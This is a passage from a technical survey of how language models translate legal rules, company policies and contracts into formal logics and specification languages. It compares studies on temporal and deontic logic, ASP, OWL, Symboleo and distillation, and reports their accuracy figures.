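Governatori argued that linear temporal logic may be unable to represent real norms. His test case is an invented privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, although destroying the information before anyone looks at it compensates for the breach. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

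He wrote prohibitions with G and permissions with F, because the two operators are duals, as obligation and permission are. The rule on medical information then became "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information". If a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information, it has made up for one breach, but it had no right to collect the medical information. All the formulas are still true. The medical rule holds trivially, because its condition is false once somebody has collected personal information.

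Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They dropped the permission and wrote one formula each for runs that comply, runs in which the company makes up for every breach, and runs with a breach that nothing repairs. Every possible run falls into exactly one of the three groups, and Governatori's awkward case lands among the violations. The same works for the refund rule:

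- no unapproved refund: G ¬unapproved_issue
- every unapproved refund reported: F unapproved_issue ∧ G(unapproved_issue → F report)
- at least one never reported: F(unapproved_issue ∧ G ¬report)

The reply succeeds for classifying conduct, which is all that most compliance checks need. But it has a cost that Alechina and colleagues do not discuss. Their formula for medical information refers to the court order, since no permission is left to refer to. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent as well, a programmer would have to find and change every formula that mentions the court order. In defeasible deontic logic, one new permission would do. (Computation tree logic, a related logic, can also state that some possible future contains an event.)

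### Other notations

Many more languages exist. Sileno and Marino, in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, list thirteen notations or families of notations for norms and contracts from roughly the past decade, among them Symboleo, which is for contracts. Six notations that often appear in work on legal rules are:

| Notation | Designed for | The refund rule in it | Software |
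|---|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML | Exchanging legal rules as XML, with links to their sources | A ban, a permission and an "override" statement | Needs conversion, for example to defeasible deontic logic |
| Reified input/output logic | Pairing conditions with duties, with events treated as objects | An unapproved refund as the condition, a report as the duty | No widely used solver of its own |
| PROLEG | Japanese civil law, including who has to prove what | A general rule, with approval as an exception to prove | Runs on Prolog |
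| Catala | Calculating taxes and benefits from statutes | A test of the amount and the approval, without deontic operators | Compiles to ordinary program code |
| OWL | Defining classes of things and their relations | A class of compliant refunds and a class of violating ones | OWL reasoners |
| ODRL | Permissions to use digital content | A prohibition with a limit on the amount, and a duty | No dedicated solver |

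LegalRuleML is better for storing rules than for running them. Robaldo and colleagues found no reasoner that works on it directly, although the largest collection in the format, an encoding of the EU's data protection regulation, contains about 1,000 rules. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif have written a converter for a subset of the standard. The converter turns an ordered list, such as a fine, then community service, then prison, into a chain of duties in defeasible deontic logic.

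OWL has reasoners, but Robaldo and colleagues consider it unclear how to use it to model duties that make up for a breach. SHACL, a language for checking linked data against constraints, is one alternative. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, 2026) uses a language model to translate institutional policies into SHACL. The system records which rule overrides which, but only as a note that another program would have to act on.

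The format of a company's data can also determine which formal language to choose. According to *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), few legal reasoners can read RDF, the standard format for linked data, and converting very large data sets is impractically slow.

### Which languages models write well

A formal language can suit a text and still be a poor choice if the model makes mistakes in it. In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) argued that developers can choose a language that suits the model, because programs can efficiently convert many logical problems from one formal language into another. They compared ASP with Pyke, a rule language for Python, while varying how much help the prompt gave, and found differences in accuracy of up to 53 percentage points. They also recommended descriptive names, because "Rains → WetStreet" helps a model more than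 "p1 → p2".

*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, September 2025) extended the comparison to four notations, seven models and eight prompt styles. A model translated a short puzzle, with statements such as "Each tumpus is a wumpus", and a solver answered the question. The table gives the percentage of right answers on two sets of puzzles, one of 500 and one of 600, averaged over the prompt styles. NLTK and FOL are two ways of writing first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and the same prover solves both.

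| Model | Pyke | ASP | NLTK | FOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 45.8 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 61.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Llama-8B | 20.8 | 6.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 1.4 | 24.0 | 15.8 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 85.5 |

First-order logic (FOL) did best on average, but DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model tested, did best with answer set programming (ASP). Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The syntax used to write the formulas also mattered. DeepSeek-8B did twice as well with FOL syntax as with NLTK syntax, while DeepSeek-V3 did better with NLTK. The prompt mattered too, since GPT-4o-mini averaged 73% with FOL but reached 100% in its best run.

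The mistakes differed by language. Models left out line breaks in Pyke and misplaced brackets in first-order logic. In ASP, they combined the two negations, writing "-not" where the rule needed either "-" or "not". This mistake is harmless because the solver rejects it. But the solver would accept "-approved" where the rule needs "not approved", and the verdict would change for every refund with no approval record.

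These puzzles contain no duties, permissions or exceptions, so first-order logic's lead on them is weak evidence about policies. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, January 2026) used 103 cases that are closer to policies, nearly half of them typical of medical ethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to prove is that you ought to give it. GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model translated the premises, an explanation and the conclusion into one of four logics, and a theorem prover looked for a proof. If the prover found none, the model could revise the explanation up to three times.

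The logics tested were first-order logic, the standard system of deontic logic, and two systems that critics of the standard system developed for duties that arise after a breach. GPT-4o did best with the standard system, reaching a proof in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%) with the fewest revisions. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer proofs, partly because it needs an extra premise to get from "you must" to "you may", a step built into the standard system. First-order logic did best on everyday reasoning, however.

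Despite this result, the standard system is not a good choice for the refund rule, because it cannot express the kind of duty the rule contains. The success rate also counts proofs that the model obtained by adding premises. In the fever case, GPT-4o's revision for the standard system added, in effect, that you ought to treat the patient once the reason against treatment no longer applies. Adding a premise is acceptable when the task is to complete an argument, but someone who did so while translating a statute would be making law. Farjami and colleagues add that they tested only two models and fairly simple, structured explanations.

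Sileno and Marino compared ODRL with DCPL, which Sileno co-designed. Neither notation has a solver, so they needed a different test. Four models translated 48 short scenarios into each notation, back into English, and into the notation again. The English translated back from DCPL was closer to the original, scoring 0.78 to 0.83 on a similarity scale, against 0.58 to 0.75 for ODRL. With ODRL, the two formal versions had almost the same structure every time, but the values filled into it matched only 36% to 51% of the time. Overall agreement between the formal versions ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 for DCPL and from 0.36 to 0.49 for ODRL.

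Giving GPT-5-mini the formal definition of the notation, without examples, made its formal versions agree more with each other but made its English differ more from the source. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of an accurate translation, because a model that omits a deadline both times can still produce matching formal versions.

In *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking*, Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner had models translate British traffic rules on junctions into OWL. Each rule yields a class for the situation, such as a vehicle at a stop sign, with two disjoint subclasses, Compliant and Violating. Software checks the syntax and structure of each draft and returns faulty ones to the model. One draft omitted the declaration that the two subclasses are disjoint, and the model added it after the check. The paper describes how models from Google, Mistral,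 Anthropic and Meta compare but gives no accuracy figures.

Two of the printed examples suggest why structural checks are not enough. In Rule 171, stopping behind the line is a "MUST", which the Highway Code reserves for legal requirements, while waiting for a safe gap is advice, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. The OWL version puts drivers who fail to do either into the same Violating class. Rule 172 requires drivers to give way at broken white lines, where there may also be a sign, but one of the two printed versions applies the duty only if there is a sign. Sartor and colleagues present the encoding of Rule 171 as correct, and acknowledge that their checks cover form more than meaning.

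### Choosing by task

None of these studies compares languages on real policies with current models, so the choice should depend first on the task. Defeasible deontic logic is the best fit for a text with many exceptions and explicit permissions, because each new exception is one more rule and a lawyer can match rules to sentences. SMT-LIB suits limits, sums and the search for loopholes. Temporal logic suits rules about the order of steps, as in a refund desk's workflow, with a clock or an end-of-day event for deadlines. Prolog and ASP suit routine checks on complete records, provided the company accepts treating anything not on file as not having happened. LegalRuleML is worth the extra conversion for publishing rules or sharing them with other organisations.

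If two languages would both work, the retailer can have its own model translate about twenty clauses into each and count the errors that the solver does not catch. ASP is enough for the refund rule alone if the payment records are complete. Once head office adds its gift-card ban and the branches ask for exceptions, defeasible deontic logic is the better choice, and the ASP-based implementation can run it on the same records.

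## Translating a legal provision step by step

After the retailer chooses a formal language, a model has to translate the policy into rules. Horner and colleagues compared several ways of prompting and training models to write such rules in defeasible deontic logic, using the complaint-handling part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code.

### Finding the norms

A regulation also contains text that isn't a norm, such as definitions and statements that set up an authority. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline from Bologna that picks the duties out of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), Digital Services Act and AI Act. A keyword search first keeps every sentence with a word such as "shall", "must" or "should". Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, then classifies each sentence in context, because EU drafters also use "shall"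 where nobody has a duty. For example, the sentence that a national coordinator "shall be responsible" for supervision sets up a competence.

The search kept 1,651 sentences. The model classified 1,402 of them as obligations or prohibitions and 184 as statements that create a legal status. Two legal experts checked each sentence in a random sample of 30 per regulation, and the model's classification passed in 84% of cases.

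For each duty, the model next extracts who bears it, the required action, the thing acted on, any standard to meet, the beneficiary, and the pre-conditions, including exceptions. It got the bearer right in 90% of cases and the action in 91%, but the pre-conditions in only 70%. For the GDPR, it got the pre-conditions right in 45% of cases.

That last figure mostly reflects disagreement between the two experts. The team counted an answer as wrong whenever they disagreed, and on GDPR pre-conditions they agreed only 48% of the time. Both experts therefore rejected the model's answer in only about 3% of cases. The model scored much higher on the AI Act, at 89%, probably because the team took most of the prompt's examples from it.

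The team did not evaluate the text search, although its misses are the hardest errors to repair. The model can discard a sentence that the search wrongly kept, but it isn't given the sentences that the search missed. If the retailer had written "Refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval", the search would have missed the rule. The search also doesn't look for "may", so it misses most permissions.

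*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency, illustrates how much a search by surface features can miss. On one proposed rule, the first search found 569 obligations, and a second pass over whole sections added 278, many of them in the passive voice or inside definitions. Extracting something that was not an obligation was rarer. In an audit of 66 obligations extracted from another rule, three were wrong, all from sentences such as "EPA may publish", which gives the agency discretion and does not bind the companies it regulates.

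### Splitting clauses and naming atoms

Horner and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 cut the telecoms code into pieces. It split lists of more than two items into separate pieces and left shorter lists whole. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) extracts rules from instruction documents in phases. One phase copies the normative passages word for word, which lets a reviewer trace each rule back to its sentence, and a later phase splits bundled obligations. In the final phase, an ordinary program checks for rules with no basis in the text and passages that no rule covers.

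The next step is to choose the atoms. Horner and colleagues prompt the model to use small ones, so that an urgent complaint becomes `complaint(X), urgent(X)` rather than `urgentComplaint(X)`. Rules about complaints in general then apply to urgent ones too.

The models were worse at consistently using the same atom for the same thing. The expert version uses resolvable15Days(X) in several clauses, but most models switched between names such as resolveIn15Days(X), resolvedBy15Days(X) and cannotResolveIn15Days(X). A solver treats these as unrelated statements, so a fact recorded under one name does not trigger a rule that uses another. One model produced 96 atoms for a text where the experts used 69.

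### Writing the rules for closing a complaint

Clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv) of the code allows a supplier to close a complaint only with the consent of the consumer or former customer, or if the supplier has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). With rule names added, a complete translation is:

```
ban:      complaint(X) ⇒ [O] -closeComplaint(X)
consent:  complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
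clause_c: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.c(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
clause_d: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.d(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
clause_e: complaint(X), complied8.2.1.e(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)
```

One sentence becomes five rules: four permissions and one ban. All the conditions to the left of an arrow must hold, so each alternative joined by "or" needs its own rule. The ban comes from the word "only", which is easy to overlook. Under one draft, which had the four permissions but not the ban, a supplier could close any complaint because nothing forbade it.

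The reference to other clauses causes a problem that isn't visible in this clause alone. The models wrote suitable atoms for compliance with clauses (c), (d) and (e), but did not use those atoms when translating those clauses. As a result, no rule establishes that the supplier has complied, so the three permissions never apply. Showing the models several clauses at once did not fix this. Horner and colleagues suggest a separate pass after the first draft to connect the references.

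They also left out rankings between rules, because the text they were translating rarely needed them. When the consumer consents, both `ban` and `consent` apply, and without a ranking the solver accepts neither conclusion. The supplier is then permitted to close the complaint only in the weak sense that no prohibition stands.

### Repairing the syntax

Some drafts break the rules of the formal language. In an early one, closing a complaint was obligatory if the complaint was already closed. Horner and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt forbidding the same atom on both sides of an arrow, which fixed the error. They developed much of the prompt this way. In it, they tell the model to write one conclusion per rule and to use several rules for "or", and they end with three worked examples.

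In languages that resemble ordinary code, correct syntax takes more work. Wang and colleagues had models write Python code for the Z3 solver and found errors in about a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs. Most were type mismatches, such as a number where the solver expects a true-or-false value. The other models needed more correction, and Llama often mixed SMT-LIB with Python. A program can catch these errors and send the error messages back to the model. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies the same idea to meaning. It translates a traffic rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then repairs the draft if a solver finds that the two formal versions differ.

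### Scoring a draft

Horner and colleagues judged each draft by six questions. The faults in the table all come from drafts of the complaint-closing clause.

| Question | A draft that fails it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the draft cover the whole clause? | The permissions are there, but the ban is missing |
| 2. Is the rule valid in form and not redundant? | Closing the complaint is a condition of the duty to close it |
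| 3. Does the rule mean something the text supports? | Informing the customer of a resolution permits closing |
| 4. Is the operator right? | Consent makes closing obligatory |
| 5. Are the conditions right? | The ban lists the absence of all four exceptions |
| 6. Are the atom names clear, and reused where possible? | compliedWithClauseC(X) does not show which clause it means |

The first question applies to the clause as a whole and the others to each rule. If a rule fails one question, it automatically fails the later ones. A clause's success score is

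S = m × (average over its rules of the share of questions 2 to 6 passed)

where m is 1 if the draft is complete and 0.5 if it isn't. A stricter version counts only clauses with a perfect score.

One of the paper's faulty drafts has five rules. The consent rule passes every question and gets 1. The three rules about other clauses fail only on their names and get 0.8 each. The ban has unnecessary conditions, so it fails questions 5 and 6 and gets 0.6. If the draft has no other faults, it scores 0.8.

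The score measures how much of a draft is sound, not how much harm it would do. An otherwise perfect draft that omits the ban scores 0.5. A draft that has all five rules but requires suppliers to close a complaint upon consent gets 0.4 for that rule and 0.88 for the clause. It therefore scores higher than a draft whose worst faults are redundant conditions and unclear names. A company that uses such a score to decide which drafts a lawyer should read would do better to send every draft that fails question 1 or 4, whatever its total.

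### Comparing prompts, fine-tuning and stages

Horner and colleagues also counted matches with an expert version (the gold standard) to compare their results with those of the older grammar-based system. The expert version has 52 rules for the 22 clauses in sections 8.2.1(a) to (c). In the table, a conclusion match means that the model's rule has the same conclusion as an expert rule, and a full match means that the conditions agree too. Recall is the share of the 52 expert rules that have a full match, and precision is the share of the model's rules that have one.

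| Method | Model | Rules written | Conclusion matches | Full matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause per prompt | o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 | 69% | 63% |
| One clause per prompt | o4-mini | 51 | 39 | 30 | 58% | 59% |
| One clause per prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 42 | 31 | 60% | 66% |
| One clause per prompt | GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 | 62% | 68% |
| All clauses at once | o4-mini | 47 | 41 | 36 | 69% | 77% |
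| All clauses at once | DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 27 | 23 | 44% | 74% |
| All clauses at once | GPT-4o | 36 | 30 | 29 | 56% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned, setting 1 | GPT-4o | 33 | 30 | 24 | 46% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned, setting 2 | GPT-4o | 45 | 41 | 36 | 69% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, setting 3 | GPT-4o | 45 | 42 | 35 | 67% | 78% |
| Atoms first, then rules | DeepSeek-R1 for both | 44 | 36 | 27 | 52% | 61% |
| Atoms first, then rules | DeepSeek-R1, then GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 29 | 56% | 66% |

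Giving GPT-4o all the clauses at once produced the highest precision, 81%, though the paper's text attributes that figure to the fine-tuned model. The output was less detailed, however. GPT-4o wrote 36 rules, compared with 47 when it was given single clauses, because it often merged facts that needed separate rules. DeepSeek-R1 lost even more detail. O4-mini was the exception and improved in both precision and detail. The method could not be scored for o3 because its output did not follow the required format.

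The team tried two other ways of getting models to reuse atoms. Showing the model all its earlier translations lowered the success scores slightly. Giving it only a list of the earlier atoms increased reuse, but the model put atoms into clauses where they did not belong, and the team dropped the idea. They suggest selecting only the atoms relevant to the clause at hand, or merging similar atoms before writing any rules.

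The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on examples of the task, using 44 clauses from other sections of the code. OpenAI's automatic settings led to overfitting, in which a model learns its examples too closely and does worse on new text. Larger batches and a lower learning rate helped for one pass through the examples, but the scores fell after that. The best fine-tuned version matched 36 expert rules, compared with 32 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

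That gain is probably somewhat overstated. The team compared settings and numbers of passes on the same 22 clauses it used for the final test, since the other 44 had gone into training. The prompt has a similar advantage, because its instructions were based partly on faults in drafts of those 22 clauses.

The two-stage pipeline, in which one model listed the atoms and another wrote rules with them, did worst overall. Changing the second model made little difference, so Horner and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from the list of atoms. When DeepSeek-R1 made the list, the final rules contained 49 of the 69 expert atoms. The same model found 56 when it worked from single clauses without a separate list.

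Stages can work better inside a single prompt. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate into Prolog 20 rules that German courts had derived from the road sign for a solid white line. They prompted the model to identify the parts of the rule, describe the traffic scene in plain words, write the Prolog code, and set out the result with a short explanation. This produced 15 correct translations, compared with 12 from direct translation with 19 worked examples and 11 from translation of a simplified English version. With only 20 rules, a lead of three could be due to chance.

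One of their examples shows the purpose of the scene description. A driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The text omits that the two lanes are adjacent, that the line separates them and that traffic in the other lane is oncoming, but the Prolog rule must include all of these as conditions. The rule must also forbid only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane, not overtaking in general.

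A model asked to fill in what the text leaves unsaid may add conditions that the law does not contain, so a reviewer should read the scene description as closely as the code. Zin and colleagues also gave every method a list of 60 atoms taken from earlier manual translations. A vetted list like this may be safer than the lists that Horner and colleagues' models generated.

### Correct operators, incomplete rules

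In every experiment with the final prompt, the models in Horner and colleagues' study put the right operator on every atom they labelled. But no method fully matched more than 36 of the 52 expert rules.

o3 missed 16 rules. For eight of them it wrote no rule with the right conclusion, and for the other eight it wrote the right conclusion but the wrong conditions. GPT-4o, given one clause at a time, missed ten of each kind. The best fine-tuning setting cut its errors in conditions from ten to five, but left 11 rules without a matching conclusion. Training on the experts' clauses seems to have helped the model write conditions as the experts do, but not identify more duties. When GPT-4o was given all the clauses at once, only one of its 23 misses was due to wrong conditions.

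A model may read the law correctly and still have a condition marked wrong. In clause 8.2.1(b), the supplier must explain how it sets priorities if a consumer is unhappy with the timeframes or asks for urgent treatment. The experts wrote rules only for the first case. Some models wrote rules for both, and the scoring counted the extra rules as errors. For another clause, the experts wrote three rules, while the models typically wrote six that were more detailed. At most three of those six could be counted as correct.

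These quirks mainly lower precision. Recall also depends on how the experts' rules are counted. The team behind the grammar-based system counted 36 expert rules in the same sections, rather than 52, so that system's recall of 67% is not directly comparable with the 69% here. Experienced human coders working separately rarely write the same rules, and *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) found that different models' formalizations of EU law can differ substantially in the decisions that follow from them.

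The perfect score on operators also depends on the text and on how the experts read it. The telecoms code mostly uses "must" for duties. In one worked example in the prompt, the code bans disclosing personal information "except as required" to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman. The experts translated this as an obligation to disclose the information when the ombudsman asks for it. The exception itself only lifts the ban, although "required" may refer to a duty found elsewhere. A model that followed the text more literally and wrote a permission would differ from the experts.

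Kaewsawee found that Mistral 7B, a small model, correctly labelled 87% of 443 rules from institutional policies but mistook 22 of 75 permissions for obligations. A simple statistical classifier that counts words and six deontic markers reached 90%. Much of the labelling can therefore be done from the wording alone. A rule's conditions more often depend on neighbouring clauses or on what the drafter took for granted.

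Models do very well when a text spells out its conditions. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses several models to turn access-control policies into a standard format in which an obligation pairs an event with a required response. The pipeline extracted the obligations exactly from all 36 relevant sentences in its largest data set, and from all nine and all six in two others. The samples are small, and even for the largest, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 90%. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in the GDPR, where drafts were most reliable for norms with an explicit trigger and often failed on narrow exceptions and on duties that people breach by doing nothing.

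The refund rule is relatively easy to translate because its amount, approval and deadline are all in the text. A version that read "unless approved in accordance with section 4" would be harder, because the model would need to use the same atom for approval in both the rule and section 4.

### Training a smaller translator

Most companies don't have even 44 expert-written clauses. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) replace the experts with a larger model. They train a small model on the large model's output, a technique called distillation, and choose what the small model should learn by how well the large model's outputs agree with one another. The method is meant for chatbots whose answers must agree with company policy. Amazon's framework in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*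 performs this kind of check.

The large model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, translates each text into SMT-LIB ten times. Z3 then groups the translations that are logically equivalent, meaning that it can find no case in which they differ. The spread over the groups gives the entropy, a measure of disagreement:

SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. Suppose eight of ten equally likely translations of the refund rule have "above 500" and two have "500 or more". With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 1.61 if they formed five groups of two.

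At low entropy, the method takes a translation from the largest group. At medium entropy, the large model chooses between the two largest groups. At high entropy, the method either merges the top two translations or discards the example. Hou and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the selected translations.

They tested it on FOLIO, a collection of logic problems. The untrained model produced a formula equivalent to the reference on its first attempt for 15.6% of the problems. Ordinary distillation raised this to 39.9% and the stratified method to 44.1%. With ten attempts, the untrained model produced at least one correct formula for 21.9% of the problems, compared with 50.3% after ordinary distillation and 55.2% after the stratified method. Qwen3-14B, an untrained model twice the size, scored 42.7% with either one or ten attempts.

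Most of the gain thus came from distillation itself, with four or five points from sorting by entropy. In the paper's follow-up analyses, the finished model scored much lower, 24% on one attempt and 31% on ten, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The analyses still support the idea behind the method, since training only on low-entropy examples gave 23.5% on the first attempt, against 18.5% for high-entropy ones.

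It is unclear how much this would help with legal norms. FOLIO's problems contain no deontic operators, and the prompt supplies the atoms, so the model does not have to produce them, which was the step that caused most of the trouble in Horner and colleagues' two-stage pipeline.

Agreement between translations also does little to catch a mistake that the large model makes every time. The only worked example in the prompt that Hou and colleagues print contains an error. The premise that Rina is either a student or unaware that caffeine is a drug, "but not both", becomes a formula meaning that she is both or neither. The next premise has the same error. If the large model copied this error in all ten translations, the entropy would be zero, and the wrong formula would go into the training data.

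## Translating a contract

The refund rule applies to every clerk in the same way for as long as the policy stands, but a contract binds particular parties to each other, and their duties change as they perform it. If the retailer orders stock from a supplier, the supplier's duty to deliver might start when it receives the order, pause while a bill is unpaid, and end when the goods reach the warehouse. A formal version has to track these changes.

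### What contracts add to general rules

Each duty in a contract has a debtor, who must perform it, and a creditor, who can demand performance. Events create and end these duties. Some duties outlast the contract, such as a promise to keep its terms secret for six months afterwards. A party can also share the work, as when a seller hires a carrier but remains liable for the delivery.

Contracts also give the parties legal powers. A power is the ability to change someone's legal position, for example by cancelling an order and so ending the seller's duty to deliver. If a buyer has only permission to send a cancellation notice, and not the power to cancel, sending it breaks no rule but the seller must still deliver. *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes*, an early account of contracts as states and transitions, expresses the power to create a legal relation as two conditions: the party is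 able to exercise the power, and the relation holds in every state that follows.

The refund rule contains something similar, because a manager's approval changes what the clerk may do. The translations so far treat approval as a fact about the refund. That is enough unless we also need to represent who can approve a refund or whether a manager can withdraw an approval.

A remedy for a breach often gives one side a new duty and the other a new power. For example, a buyer who pays late may owe a fee, while the seller gains the power to hold back the goods.

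### A sale contract in Symboleo

Symboleo, from the University of Ottawa, is a formal language for contracts. *Symboleo* (Sharifi, Parvizimosaed et al., 2020) introduced it, and *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo* (Parvizimosaed, Sharifi et al., 2022) gives a fuller account. The language has five main concepts. A role is a position, such as buyer, that a particular company fills once the contract is made. An asset is a thing of value, and an event happens at a point in time. An obligation is a duty that one role owes another. A power is a role's right to create, change, suspend or end obligations and other powers.

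Both papers use a contract for the sale of meat. Shortened, and with made-up dates and amounts, it reads:

> 1. The seller shall deliver the meat before 10 June.
> 2. The buyer shall pay 10,000 dollars before 1 June.
> 3. If the buyer pays late, it shall pay a fee of 5% on top, and the seller may suspend all its obligations until it has received the full amount.

A simplified specification that follows the one in the 2022 paper is:

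```
Domain meatSale
  Seller isA Role;  Buyer isA Role;  Meat isA Asset;
  Delivered isA Event with item: Meat, due: Date;
  Paid isA Event with amount: Number, due: Date;
  PaidLate isA Event with amount: Number;
endDomain

Declarations
  goods:     Meat;
  delivered: Delivered with item := goods, due := 10 June;
  paid:      Paid with amount := 10000, due := 1 June;
  paidLate:  PaidLate with amount := 10500;

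Obligations
  deliver: O(seller, buyer, true, happensBefore(delivered, delivered.due));
  pay:     O(buyer, seller, true, happensBefore(paid, paid.due));
  payLate: violates(pay.instance) →
             O(buyer, seller, true, happens(paidLate, _));

Powers
  suspend: violates(pay.instance) →
             P(seller, buyer, true, suspends(deliver.instance));
  resume:  happensWithin(paidLate, suspension(deliver.instance)) →
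             P(buyer, seller, true, resumes(deliver.instance));
```

An obligation lists the debtor, the creditor, a condition for the duty to take effect (the antecedent) and the result the debtor must bring about. Here the antecedent is always `true`, so there is no further condition. The part before an arrow is the trigger, which creates the duty or power. P stands for power, not permission, and the holder of the power is listed first.

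The first two clauses become one obligation each. The third becomes an obligation and two powers, and translating it required two decisions that a lawyer should see. Clause 3 lets the seller suspend *all* its obligations, but the specification lets it suspend only delivery. The parties probably meant only delivery, because the full contract also obliges the seller to keep the contract's terms confidential. The word "until" suggests that payment automatically ends the suspension, but in the specification payment only gives the buyer a power to end it.

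### The life cycle of an obligation

Each obligation is always in one of several states, and 28 axioms determine when obligations, powers and whole contracts move between states.

| State | How an obligation gets there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The trigger has occurred, but the antecedent is not yet true | Delivery that depends on payment, before the buyer pays |
| In effect | The antecedent is true | Delivery, from the start of the contract above |
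| Suspended | A party uses a power, or the whole contract pauses | Delivery, after the seller reacts to a missed payment |
| Fulfilled | The debtor brings about the result | Payment on 30 May |
| Violated | The debtor fails to do so in time | No payment before 1 June |
| Discharged | The antecedent can no longer become true | Delivery that depends on payment before 1 June, if none arrives |
| Terminated | A party uses a power to end the duty or the contract | Delivery, after the buyer cancels |

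One tool takes a list of dated events and works out the resulting states. If the buyer misses the deadline and later pays 10,500 dollars, `pay` stays violated and `payLate` becomes fulfilled. Parvizimosaed and colleagues ran six such scenarios on the full contract, and all gave the results they expected. But one expected result looks wrong, because it has the seller breaching its duty of confidentiality when the buyer discloses the contract's contents. The event `disclosed` identifies the contract but not who disclosed it, so a leak by either party breaches both parties' duties.

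A second tool uses the model checker nuXmv to examine every possible run of the contract. It found that the contract might never end. If delivery is suspended and the buyer misses both the original payment deadline and the late-payment deadline (which the team added), nothing can restart delivery and the contract stays open. The tool also found that the seller might have to deliver before the buyer pays. The translation is correct on this point, since no clause makes delivery wait for payment, but a seller would want to know it before signing. Each check took less than a second. A later evaluation, *Model-checking legal contracts with SymboleoPC* (Parvizimosaed, Roveri and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the tool can handle contracts of realistic size.

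These results also depend on the team's manual translation of the Symboleo specification into the model checker's language. Under the full contract, the buyer may cancel only if delivery is more than ten days late. The Symboleo specification keeps the ten-day condition, but in the printed nuXmv version the buyer gains the power to cancel as soon as delivery is late.

Once a contract is signed, its specification can be the basis for monitoring it. Rasti and colleagues (2022) describe *Symboleo2SC*, which generates smart contracts. These are programs that monitor a contract or carry out parts of it, often on a blockchain.

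### The Ottawa experiment

In *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts*, Zitouni, Anda and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of language models on Symboleo. They tried 38 prompts on GPT-4o, all for the same four-clause contract, in which a customer orders a computer, pays a deposit of 15% to 20% and owes the rest within ten days of delivery. If delivery is late, the customer may cancel or take 5% off the price.

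The prompts combined up to four components: Symboleo's grammar, an explanation of its main concepts, up to three example contracts with their specifications, and an emotional plea that the writer's dream career depended on the result. The examples were a vaccine supply contract (A), an energy supply agreement (B) and the meat sale (C).

Three of the researchers checked each draft for 16 types of error. A serious error, such as a missing condition, counted 4 points, wrong logic or a departure from the grammar counted 3, and a slip such as a missing keyword counted 2. The table gives some of the totals. Lower totals are better.

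| Prompt includes | No example | A | B, then A | C, then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 149 | 24 | 8 | 39 |
| Grammar and plea | 162 | 18 | 24 | 35 |
| Grammar and explanation | 199 | 10 | 15 | 41 |
| Grammar, explanation and plea | 171 | 16 | 17 | 45 |

Examples made by far the largest difference. With no help, GPT-4o scored 177. Three examples without the grammar reduced the score to 64, and adding the grammar reduced it to 39. Zitouni and colleagues write that the grammar on its own made the drafts worse, but the draft they cite, which scored 199, also had the explanation in its prompt. With only the grammar, the score was 149.

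The explanation reduced grammatical errors but introduced new ones in applying the concepts, so the totals changed little once there were examples. The plea had no consistent effect. Repeating a prompt could change the total by up to 8 points, and the team treated differences within that margin as no difference.

The choice of examples also affected the scores. Prompts with the grammar and at least one example scored between 8 and 27 without the meat sale and between 29 and 51 with it. The computer sale needs environment variables, which hold values that become known only during performance, such as the amount a customer actually pays. The meat sale's specification has no environment variables, and GPT-4o tended to leave them out when the prompt included it.

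Environment variables, grammar and syntax accounted for 49% of the errors. Another 41% were errors such as missing conditions and wrong logic. In one draft, late delivery gave the customer a power whose effect was that the price had been reduced and the customer had paid. In Symboleo, a power has to act on an obligation or the contract, so the correct version triggers a separate obligation for the reduced price.

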